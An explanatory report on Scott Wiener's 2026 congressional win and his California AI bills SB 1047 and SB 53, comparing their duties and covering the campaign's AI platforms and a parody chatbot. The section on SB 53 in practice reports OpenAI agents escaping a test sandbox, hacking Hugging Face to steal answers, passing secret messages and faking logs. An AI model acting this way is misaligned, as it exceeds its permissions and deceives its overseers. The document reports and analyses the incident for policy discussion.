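# Scott Wiener's 2026 campaign for Congress and his record on AI safety law

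## The race for Pelosi's seat and Wiener's two AI bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, won election to the US House of Representatives in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, a member of the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's city council. In January he takes over the seat that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, has held since 1987. Wiener wrote two California bills on the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. Both bills deal with frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability and computing power. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters in the district he will represent.

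### The race

Wiener was born in New Jersey, moved to San Francisco after Harvard Law School and served as a city supervisor before he went to the state senate, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He has been a senator since 2016. Miller, who covers California politics for the news site CalMatters, described him as best known for bills that speed up housing construction by cutting back the state's environmental laws. Wiener also wrote California's 2018 net neutrality law, which bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, so he had tried before SB 1047 to regulate a technology business that the federal government had left alone.

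Wiener entered the race on October 22, 2025, although he had earlier insisted that he would wait for Pelosi, who was then 85 and had not yet said whether she would run again. Bloomberg Government's *Prominent California Senator Makes Bid for Pelosi House Seat* (2025) said the announcement added to the pressure on her to step aside. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, was already running and had been urging Pelosi to make room for someone younger. Miller noted that Wiener's launch video focused far more on President Trump than on Wiener's own legislation. On November 6, Pelosi announced that she would retire, which gave San Francisco its first open House seat in nearly four decades. She later endorsed Chan.

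In California's top-two primary, all candidates appear on one ballot, and the two with the most votes advance to the general election regardless of party. Wiener and Chan advanced in June 2026 and Chakrabarti was eliminated, so voters in November chose between two Democrats. The election was on November 3. Zhou and Rivano Barros (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* that Chan conceded the next afternoon, after a new batch of results put Wiener ahead by 55.5% to 44.5%.

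AI industry money supporting Wiener became a separate dispute during the campaign. Much of the outside money in American elections moves through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one (training it further on new data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds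 every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of a given size would eventually have cost less than the $100 million threshold, and the bill would no longer have covered the model.

A "critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model that acted with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could already find elsewhere.

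Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety framework, a plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. SB 1047 called this plan a "safety and security protocol." It would have had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and under what conditions it would order a full shutdown, in enough detail that an outsider could tell whether the company had followed it. The developer would have published a redacted copy and shown the full one to California's Attorney General on request.

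Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or put it to ordinary use. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would also have had duties, including identifying customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

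Liability was the most contested part of the bill. Developers would have had to take reasonable care, but would not have been liable for everything their models did. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The Attorney General could have sued over any violation and sought court orders, damages and legal fees. The large penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10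 million and $30 million.

The bill also included whistleblower protections, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The bill itself did not fund CalCompute, which depended on a later budget appropriation.

### The votes and the veto

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30–9 the next day, according to the legislative history reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave slightly different counts, reporting 49–15 in the Assembly in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in the Senate in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Late changes to the roll probably account for both differences. Both Assembly counts total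 64, so one member seems to have switched from yes to no, and one senator seems to have added a yes vote.

The 32–1 vote cited on Wiener's campaign website took place on May 21, 2024, when the Senate first passed SB 1047 and sent it to the Assembly. The Assembly amended the bill five times between June and late August, and nine senators voted against the amended version. The 32–1 figure therefore understates the opposition to the final version, which 25 legislators across the two houses voted against. Overriding a veto in California requires two thirds of each house. The final vote met that threshold in the Senate but not in the Assembly, where 48 of 80 members voted for the bill. The Legislature let the veto stand.

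Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated September 29, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. But he accepted much of Wiener's premise, agreeing that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Pelosi had come out against the bill that summer.

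Wiener replied in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and had raised none of this while there was time to amend it. He seems right on the first point, since the worry about small models argues for a broader law and the worry about basic functions for a narrower one. Newsom's complaint about basic functions is also only partly accurate. The bill's duties applied to a model whatever its use, but the care they required concerned critical harms, and the developer of a large model that posed no such risk would mostly have faced testing, paperwork and an audit. Newsom's point about small models is harder to answer, because the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train.

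### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Assembly had passed it 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Compared with SB 1047, opposition had fallen by more than half in the Assembly but barely changed in the Senate. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, and a comparison of the two texts supports this.

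The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticized. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, now counting any later fine-tuning. The law drops the cost test and instead puts most of the duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. The Legislature responded to the governor's worry about smaller models with a finding that they may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may then be needed.

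A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

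SB 53 leaves out much of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also sets no minimum for how cautious a company's framework must be. The state can enforce little beyond the company's own published plan and a ban on materially false statements about the risks.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that didn't report an incident would be breaking the law but would owe nothing under that clause.

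SB 53 has narrower whistleblower protections than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have covered a developer's employees in general, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though other staff keep their rights under general labor law. Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on their status. SB 53 also brings back CalCompute, which again depends on an appropriation.

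Both bills give way to federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress, where Wiener will soon have a vote, could therefore override SB 53.

### One incident under both texts

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue spends $200 million on computing power to train a new model, using more than 10^26 operations. Shortly before release, it discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Nobody has been hurt so far, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware could run the model.

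If SB 1047 had become law, the company would have had to report the theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It would also have had to follow its safety plan, which might have called for a shutdown, but the bill's shutdown applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to the thief's. If the company reported late and the delay caused no harm or threat, the Attorney General could have sought a court order and legal fees but no percentage penalty. If the thief got in because the company had neglected the security the bill required, the penalty could have reached $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat violation. A court might first have had to decide whether copied weights count as stolen property.

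SB 53 requires a company to report the theft of its model weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, which makes it a "critical safety incident" under the law. The company then has 15 days from discovering the death or injury to report the incident, and faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. Even if nobody is harmed, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if the company's security fell short of what it promised in its own framework.

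The two bills differ less when the model itself causes the problem. Suppose employees find a model deceiving them to get around the company's monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 requires the company to report this within 15 days, even if no one is injured. SB 1047 would probably have covered it too, because the model acted on its own and not at a user's request, and would have given the company three days to report it.

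## How campaign coverage retold the bills and Pelosi's opposition

Newsom signed SB 53 three weeks before Wiener entered the race, so reporters could cover both bills from the first day of the campaign. Miller's launch story for CalMatters left out both and focused on Wiener's housing laws and his ban on ski masks for immigration agents. It also quoted the launch video, in which Wiener held up a photo of ancestors who had fled fascism in Europe. Wiener had chosen to introduce himself that way, so he was partly responsible for the omission.

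Shortly before Wiener launched his campaign, Politico's *Benioff backtracked. Is San Francisco ready to forget?* (2025) called SB 53 "a compromise win after a big swing and miss" that had infuriated the tech industry. Politico presented the bills as two styles of lawmaking and asked which one Wiener would take to Congress. It suggested he might prefer narrower subjects where Republicans were also willing to act, such as deepfakes and children's chatbots. He has since asked Congress for more than either bill contained. The item discussed his plan to run for Pelosi's seat but didn't mention that she had opposed SB 1047.

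Two specialist outlets gave more of the history. Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat* described SB 53's main provisions and the testing duties in the earlier SB 1047. NOTUS, a Washington news site, looked at what Pelosi's retirement meant for tech regulation and did mention that she had opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. The Associated Press titled its February 2026 profile of Wiener *A policy wonk who wants Nancy Pelosi's House seat is unafraid of a fight*.

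Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gave a fuller account in May 2026, when Wiener released his tech platform. It traced SB 1047 to his meetings in 2023 with residents worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons, noted that most AI companies opposed the bill, and reported that he got SB 53 "over the hump" a year later. The article presents this as persistence and doesn't explain what Wiener gave up to get the second bill signed. It, too, leaves out Pelosi's opposition. It also said that companies must report incidents "such as a cyberattack" to the state, which turned out that summer to overstate what the law requires.

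After the election, reporters mostly led with the bill that passed. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* opened with Wiener's successful 2025 bill. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, credited him with the first major state AI safety law and asked how much influence a freshman could have. In a December 3 Axios article, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, Lotz (2026) covered both bills in two sentences, saying that Newsom signed one and vetoed the other. She gave no reason for the different outcomes. She mentioned that Pelosi had backed Wiener's opponent but not that Pelosi had opposed his bill.

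### Why the second bill passed

Wiener gave his own account in October 2025 to the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein on their podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025). He said that AI researchers and startup founders had invited him to a series of dinners, where they worried that the labs' safety commitments were only voluntary. In 2023 he published an outline of a bill and texted it to investors and executives, including people he expected to dislike it. Hardly anyone responded. The fight began a few months after he introduced SB 1047, when several popular X accounts that favor developing AI as fast as possible attacked it. He said both supporters and opponents then argued about a much bigger bill than the one he had written. He cited polls showing nearly 80% support, though Frazier doubted that polls on such an unfamiliar subject mean much. Wiener also said he had lost some of his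 own supporters over the fight.

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier AI. According to Wiener, its members included two opponents of SB 1047 and one member more sympathetic to it. Wiener started SB 53 with the two parts of the old bill that he considered least controversial, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and promised to consider additions after the group reported. In July 2025 his office published *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which announced amendments based on the group's recommendations. The amendments added the public safety plans that became the core of the law.

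This history is the best evidence for the view that SB 1047 failed but made SB 53 possible. The veto led to the expert group, and SB 53 drew on the group's report, so Newsom received a bill built on advice he had asked for. Legislators had also learned the subject over two years of argument.

A less flattering explanation is that SB 53 passed because Wiener took out the parts that companies feared. He came close to saying so on the podcast, where he described SB 1047 as a liability law, an approach that "didn't fly", and SB 53 as a transparency law. He had already tried smaller concessions on SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it anyway. In August 2024, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, Wiener dropped a proposed state oversight division and narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before a catastrophe, partly to improve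 the bill's chances with Newsom.

Amendments continued to scale back SB 53 until late in its passage. A California Legislature committee analysis lists changes that reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took the risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. San Francisco Public Press found that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, which doesn't fit well with Wiener's description of them as uncontroversial. When its reporter asked him about the last-minute changes that November, he could not recall key details.

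The two explanations are compatible, but the cuts probably mattered more in getting Newsom to sign SB 53. The objection Newsom gave to SB 1047's computing threshold was probably not decisive, because SB 53 kept the threshold and he signed it anyway. But SB 53 dropped SB 1047's strictest duties, and Newsom now had an expert report to cite. OpenAI and other companies still raised concerns about the bill after the cuts.

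Others think Newsom was right to veto SB 1047 and that nothing of value was lost. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, argued in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and come from Washington. The Voice of San Francisco reported that she had earlier told Wiener his bill was skewed toward hypothetical dangers and largely ignored existing harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats also cited a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that the sudden jumps in ability reported in language models are a mirage.

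Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and not the technology itself. He argued that if developers became afraid to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, outside researchers would have fewer advanced systems to study and AI would become less safe. Nobody can check this prediction because the bill never took effect, but Ng's objection has held up best because it could be right even if the risks of AI are real.

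Lofgren's two arguments have held up less well. In 2024 she said that Congress and the administration were acting on AI, but more than two years later the country still has no comprehensive federal AI law. The events of summer 2026 also made it much harder to call loss of control over AI systems hypothetical, although they fell far short of the mass casualties that SB 1047 was written to prevent. Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local in September 2026 that they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still wants a federal regulator to oversee AI.

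### SB 53 in practice

Wiener predicted on the podcast that companies would mostly comply with SB 53, because any lab that ignored it would do so in public. A month after the law took effect, he told Broadband Breakfast that it was too soon to judge and that audits might return under the next governor (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*).

In June and July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision) broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. They exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Mission Local's September article, drawing on an outside investigation, described how agents left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found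 the board, and 700 joined the attack.

The state says OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold." Most of the law's incident categories require death or injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. It is less clear whether the rule on models that deceive their developers applies. Faking activity logs looks like this kind of deception, and the exception for tests meant to provoke it probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI's exercise tested hacking rather than honesty. Whether the rule applies therefore probably depends on whether the episode materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and officials and safety researchers could easily disagree about that.

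According to the California Legislature committee analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm." A broader definition might have covered the hack.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible but not certain. The agents acted on their own and defeated OpenAI's controls, which is the sort of event the bill described, but the company could have argued that stealing test answers did not make a critical harm more likely. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that SB 1047 would have let the state start on mandatory audits and further measures against such incidents. Calvin is not a neutral judge, since he worked for one of the bill's sponsors in 2024. Annual audits would have begun only in January 2026, and OpenAI's first might not have been finished by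 June.

His argument is stronger on what happened after the hack. The public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it and let METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, investigate. OpenAI restricted their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular in May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor required by law would have had less reason to accept those terms.

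OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed further incidents of agents acting without authorization, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, now want SB 53 strengthened. Newsom's office responds to criticism of the veto by pointing out that he signed SB 53 and that its drafters meant it to be updated.

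Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. She did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The threshold for reporting incidents is so high that a company could comply fully and never file a report, so the state can learn very little from a lack of reports.

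### Was Wiener the first?

The campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) presented Wiener as the first American legislator to prove he could take on Big Tech and pass "sweeping AI guardrails." After the election he made a broader claim. Defending himself against criticism of the outside money that had supported him, he told MIT Technology Review that he was the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

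The broader claim is wrong. Colorado enacted SB 205, a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, in May 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53. Colorado then repeatedly delayed the law and struggled to implement it, as Frazier pointed out on the podcast. Wiener knew about the law. When KQED asked him in August 2024 why California had not passed comprehensive AI legislation as Colorado and the European Union had, he answered that California prefers separate bills on separate problems.

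MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, gave a better reason for calling SB 53 the first of its kind: it regulates the developers of AI models, while most AI laws regulate the businesses that use them. But Colorado's act, as passed, also placed duties on developers of the systems it covered. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act, a similar bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025, but the governor had not yet signed it when Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener therefore wrote the first state law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, though not the first such bill to pass a legislature.

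### Pelosi against SB 1047

In an August 2024 statement, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and "more harmful than helpful" to California's effort to lead in AI while protecting consumers, The Voice of San Francisco reported. She relied heavily on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned that the bill would stifle innovation and damage the American AI industry. Pelosi also noted that the Legislature had many other AI proposals to choose from. Separately, eight California members of the House, including Lofgren and Khanna, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill.

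Wiener replied that SB 1047 was a "light-touch" bill and that every large lab had already promised to run the safety tests it required. This was a good answer to the claim that testing would cripple the industry, but a weaker one to the objection about liability, since a company can promise to run tests and still not want the Attorney General to sue over them.

Pelosi did not object to state regulation of technology in principle. In 2018 she stood beside Wiener to support his net neutrality bill, and her office's *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill* (2018) records her praising his "great leadership." Politico suggested a more personal motive for her change of tone: her daughter Christine, a lawyer and Democratic activist, seemed likely to run for the seat one day, and Wiener would have been a strong rival. Pelosi told KQED's *Forum* program that Politico's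 reporters "don't know what they're talking about" and that her position had nothing to do with elections.

Christine Pelosi never entered the House race. On November 10, 2025, four days after her mother announced her retirement, she began campaigning for Wiener's state Senate seat. SFist (2025) pointed out that this gave the family a reason to want Wiener to win, because his seat would open in January 2027 if he went to Congress, but otherwise not until the 2028 election. Nancy Pelosi then endorsed his opponent. The endorsement is some evidence against the idea that she made political decisions to suit her daughter's career, but it can't show what she was thinking in August 2024, when Christine still looked likely to run for the House.

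### The endorsement of Chan

Pelosi endorsed Chan on May 18, 2026, two weeks before the primary, after deciding to stay out of the race. She said Chan "stands above" the other candidates, according to Stocktonia (2026), and that San Francisco needed someone ready to fight "forcefully and effectively" while democratic values were under assault. ABC 17 News also quoted her praising Chan's understanding of the city and calling her "a mom who knows her power."

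Mission Local (2026) attributed Pelosi's lukewarm attitude toward Wiener to his announcing his campaign before she announced her retirement, which her camp took badly. A Hoover Institution commentary also treated the early announcement as his offense. This explanation does not involve AI. The SB 1047 dispute may have added to the coolness, but no source here ties it to the endorsement.

Pelosi's endorsement of Chan may have been aimed more at Chakrabarti than at Wiener. Wiener was leading by double digits in May, and CalMatters (2026) expected the endorsement to help Chan overtake Chakrabarti for second place. Pelosi had clashed with Chakrabarti when he worked for Ocasio-Cortez, and he had accused her of letting Republicans outmaneuver her.

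## What Wiener and his rivals proposed on AI

All three leading candidates in the primary wanted Congress to regulate AI. They also agreed on labels for AI-generated content and penalties for people who use deepfakes as weapons, according to Mission Local. Wiener worried most about catastrophes, Chan about lost jobs, and Chakrabarti about a few companies owning the technology.

### Wiener's federal platform

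Scott Wiener's campaign released his platform in May 2026 and posted it on its website as *Tech Policy*. He proposed a civilian-controlled federal regulator for AI safety and security. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to federal authorities, and publish complete "model specs", the documents that explain how a company has trained a model to behave. Companies could redact trade secrets, but the regulator could read the redacted text. Federal law would also protect whistleblowers.

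These proposals would roughly extend SB 53 to the whole country, with a regulator and model specs added. In February, Wiener told a Washington conference that SB 53 itself would make a good national standard, Broadband Breakfast reported. He also rejected the complaint that the law lets companies evaluate themselves. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports his answer that the public and outside experts do the evaluating, and that everyone will know which companies have poor safety plans. By May he was arguing that transparency is not enough. This was not quite a reversal, because in February he had also declined to claim that SB 53 did everything one could want.

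Most of what he added in May was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. Developers would have to meet minimum safety standards, and independent third parties would check that they did, much as SB 1047's annual auditors would have. Labs that violated the standards would pay "steep" fines. Wiener gave no figure, but he presumably meant more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a lab did so repeatedly and willfully, a court could order it to stop development until it complied.

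Under Wiener's platform, a court could halt a company's work only if the company had broken the standards on purpose and more than once, so a single reckless training run might not be enough. Under SB 1047, the release ban or a court order could have stopped even a company with no past violations. Wiener also left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

He promised to fight the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House had passed, and to defend the states' right to govern "when Washington won't." He didn't explain what should happen to California's law if the federal government does regulate AI.

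Wiener's economic proposals were broad and short on detail. He wanted to expand unemployment insurance quickly as an emergency step, though not as a complete answer to job losses, and he saw AI as another reason to pass Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance. To pay for programs for displaced workers, he proposed taxing AI companies and other businesses that profit greatly from AI, such as a drug maker that used it to develop scores of new medicines. He did not name a rate or explain how tax officials would distinguish AI profits from other profits, which would be difficult.

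### Chakrabarti and Chan

Chakrabarti thought such proposals were far too small. In April, Mission Local (2026) interviewed him and Chan about technology, but Wiener declined to take part. Chakrabarti argued that AI threatened to eliminate half of all jobs and might wipe out humanity, as many tech leaders were warning. He also argued that a few chief executives were making the decisions for everyone else.

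He proposed a Federal AI Safety Administration that would test models and license their training. A lab would get a license only after agreeing to follow federal safety standards. This is an advantage over Wiener's platform because a license lets the government intervene before a dangerous model exists, whereas fines and court orders come after a company has broken the rules.

Chakrabarti also wanted the public to own part of the industry. A National AI Lab, with no shareholders, would do safety research, and the government would take stakes in AI companies, on the grounds that language models learn from the sum of human labor. If the AI boom was a bubble and the companies asked for a bailout, he wanted the government to buy them cheaply and turn them into public utilities. He proposed a right to a federal job for everyone, in fields such as infrastructure, clean energy and teaching. His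 model was the German car industry, where labor has seats on company boards and where, he said, workers came out of automation earning twice as much as Americans. But a government with shares in AI companies would profit from the same rapid growth that its safety agency might need to restrain.

Chan doubted that AI was advancing as fast as the industry claimed. She called it "automation and algorithms, maybe on steroids" and thought it might prove to be a bubble. She wanted separate rules for AI in health care, education, entertainment and the workplace, all written to protect safety and jobs. If a clinic used AI for diagnosis, for example, she would ask whether the system was safe and whether it was replacing medical staff. When asked which single technology law she would pass, she chose one on how young people use ChatGPT.

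The case for Chan's approach is that it doesn't depend on a forecast. Faulty diagnostic software can hurt patients this year whether or not models keep improving, and the agencies that oversee hospitals already know a good deal about them. Newsom made a related point in his veto message. Chan also wanted to prevent layoffs, while the unemployment benefits Wiener proposed would help people only after they lost their jobs.

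Later events have undercut her doubts about the technology itself. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face within months of the interview, and rules written for hospitals, schools and workplaces would probably not have applied to that attack.

The three candidates' positions before the June primary were as follows.

| Issue | Wiener | Chakrabarti | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Federal regulator, minimum standards, outside checks | Federal testing agency, licenses for training | Separate rules for each sector |
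| Jobs | Larger unemployment benefits, Medicare for All | Federal job guarantee, Medicare for All | Rules to prevent job losses |
| Wealth and ownership | Tax on AI companies and on others' AI profits | Public stakes in AI companies, taxes on profits and wealth | Breaking up monopolies |
| State AI laws | Protect them while Congress fails to act | Let states go further than Congress | Let states and cities go further than Congress |
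| New data centers | Allow them, with fees and limits on costs to the public | Moratorium | Moratorium |

### The data center moratorium

Wiener and his rivals disagreed most clearly about data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez had called for a national moratorium on building large AI data centers. Nearby residents complain about the noise, and critics elsewhere object to higher electricity prices and to how much power and water the centers use.

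Chan and Wiener each explained their position to Mission Local (2026) in August. Chan wanted construction to stop until Congress passed comprehensive rules on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects. She argued that America could lead the world in AI without burdening working people and their communities. She also pointed out that she was the only candidate to have signed the AI Pact, a pledge to put people first and hold AI companies accountable. Chakrabarti, who was out of the race by then, had supported a moratorium as leverage for negotiating regulations with the companies.

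Wiener argued that a blanket moratorium would instead weaken the United States' leverage, because AI companies were already building data centers overseas and would build more of them there. He preferred to let construction continue, with federal standards to keep the cost of data centers out of household electricity and water bills, a fee on new data centers to pay for transmission lines, and faster approval for those that ran on clean energy.

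Who is right about leverage depends largely on how easily the companies can move. Wiener's argument is weaker for companies based in San Francisco, because American law would still apply to them wherever they kept their computers. SB 53's thresholds, for instance, are based on a developer's computing and revenue, not where its machines are. But his argument has some merit on enforcement, because an American inspector can visit a building in Nevada much more easily than one abroad.

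A moratorium would protect household bills from further increases more reliably than Wiener's plan. It would prevent new data centers from adding to demand for power, whereas his plan depends on regulators dividing the costs of a shared grid correctly. A moratorium would do less for safety, at least at first, because companies could keep training more capable models in their existing data centers.

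### The chatbot

On August 3, Wiener's campaign launched ConnieChan.ai, a chatbot that answered questions in the voice of his opponent, Connie Chan. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026). The chatbot introduced itself as "Connie", an AI trained to say no to everything, and visitors could ask it about Chan's record on housing, transit and policing. Two billboards in the Richmond District, which Chan represents on the Board of Supervisors, advertised it with the slogan "Let's do nothing together."

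Wiener's spokesman, Joe Arellano, said the campaign wanted to "lean into the AI craze" in the city, Gazetteer SF reported in *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic*. Jason McDaniel, a political scientist at San Francisco State University, told the outlet he had never seen a chatbot in a city campaign before. He thought the novelty might make the attack more memorable and attract press coverage, although attack ads have very little effect on voters.

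Coverage soon shifted to the chatbot's comments about the accent and citizenship of Chan, who moved to the United States from Hong Kong as a teenager. Mission Local reported that Pelosi objected that women should not have to fight AI "putting words into our mouths," and that Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis also condemned the impersonation. Chan told a television crew that mocking women and immigrants was unacceptable, according to 48 Hills' *Wiener’s attacks on Chan backfire, badly* (2026), a column hostile to Wiener.

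Wiener first defended the chatbot as a parody. He then accused Chan's staff of flooding it with malicious questions about her race, accent, gender and citizenship, which Chan denied. On August 7 he took it down and apologized, saying it had "clearly missed the mark."

His side's defenses were hard to reconcile. The campaign said the chatbot had rejected attempts to provoke it, but GrowSF's *Fake Outrage Season Is Here* (2026), a defense by a political group that had endorsed Wiener, acknowledged that repeated prompting had produced a line about Chan's "San Francisco accent." Even if Chan's staff wrote those prompts, the campaign should have expected somebody to try, as David Evan Harris, who teaches at UC Berkeley's business school, argued to Axios. He noted that bias in AI systems is well documented and that Wiener is a prominent voice on AI policy. The criticism is fair, since SB 1047 would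 have required developers to guard against misuse of their models. Wiener was more consistent on disclosure. His platform calls for labels on AI-generated political content, and the chatbot told visitors that it was an AI.

Political consultants disagreed about whether the stunt had worked. Nate Ballard told Mission Local that it was "astonishingly effective" at defining Chan and had won Wiener more attention than $1 million of television advertising. Jim Ross thought it had backfired by confirming the view that Wiener was too close to the technology industry and didn't understand the Chinese community. The campaign counted 5,058 questions in 27 hours, which is a lot for a local attack ad, but some came from people trying to embarrass Wiener, and the count doesn't measure how many voters changed their minds.

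### From safety rules to a slowdown

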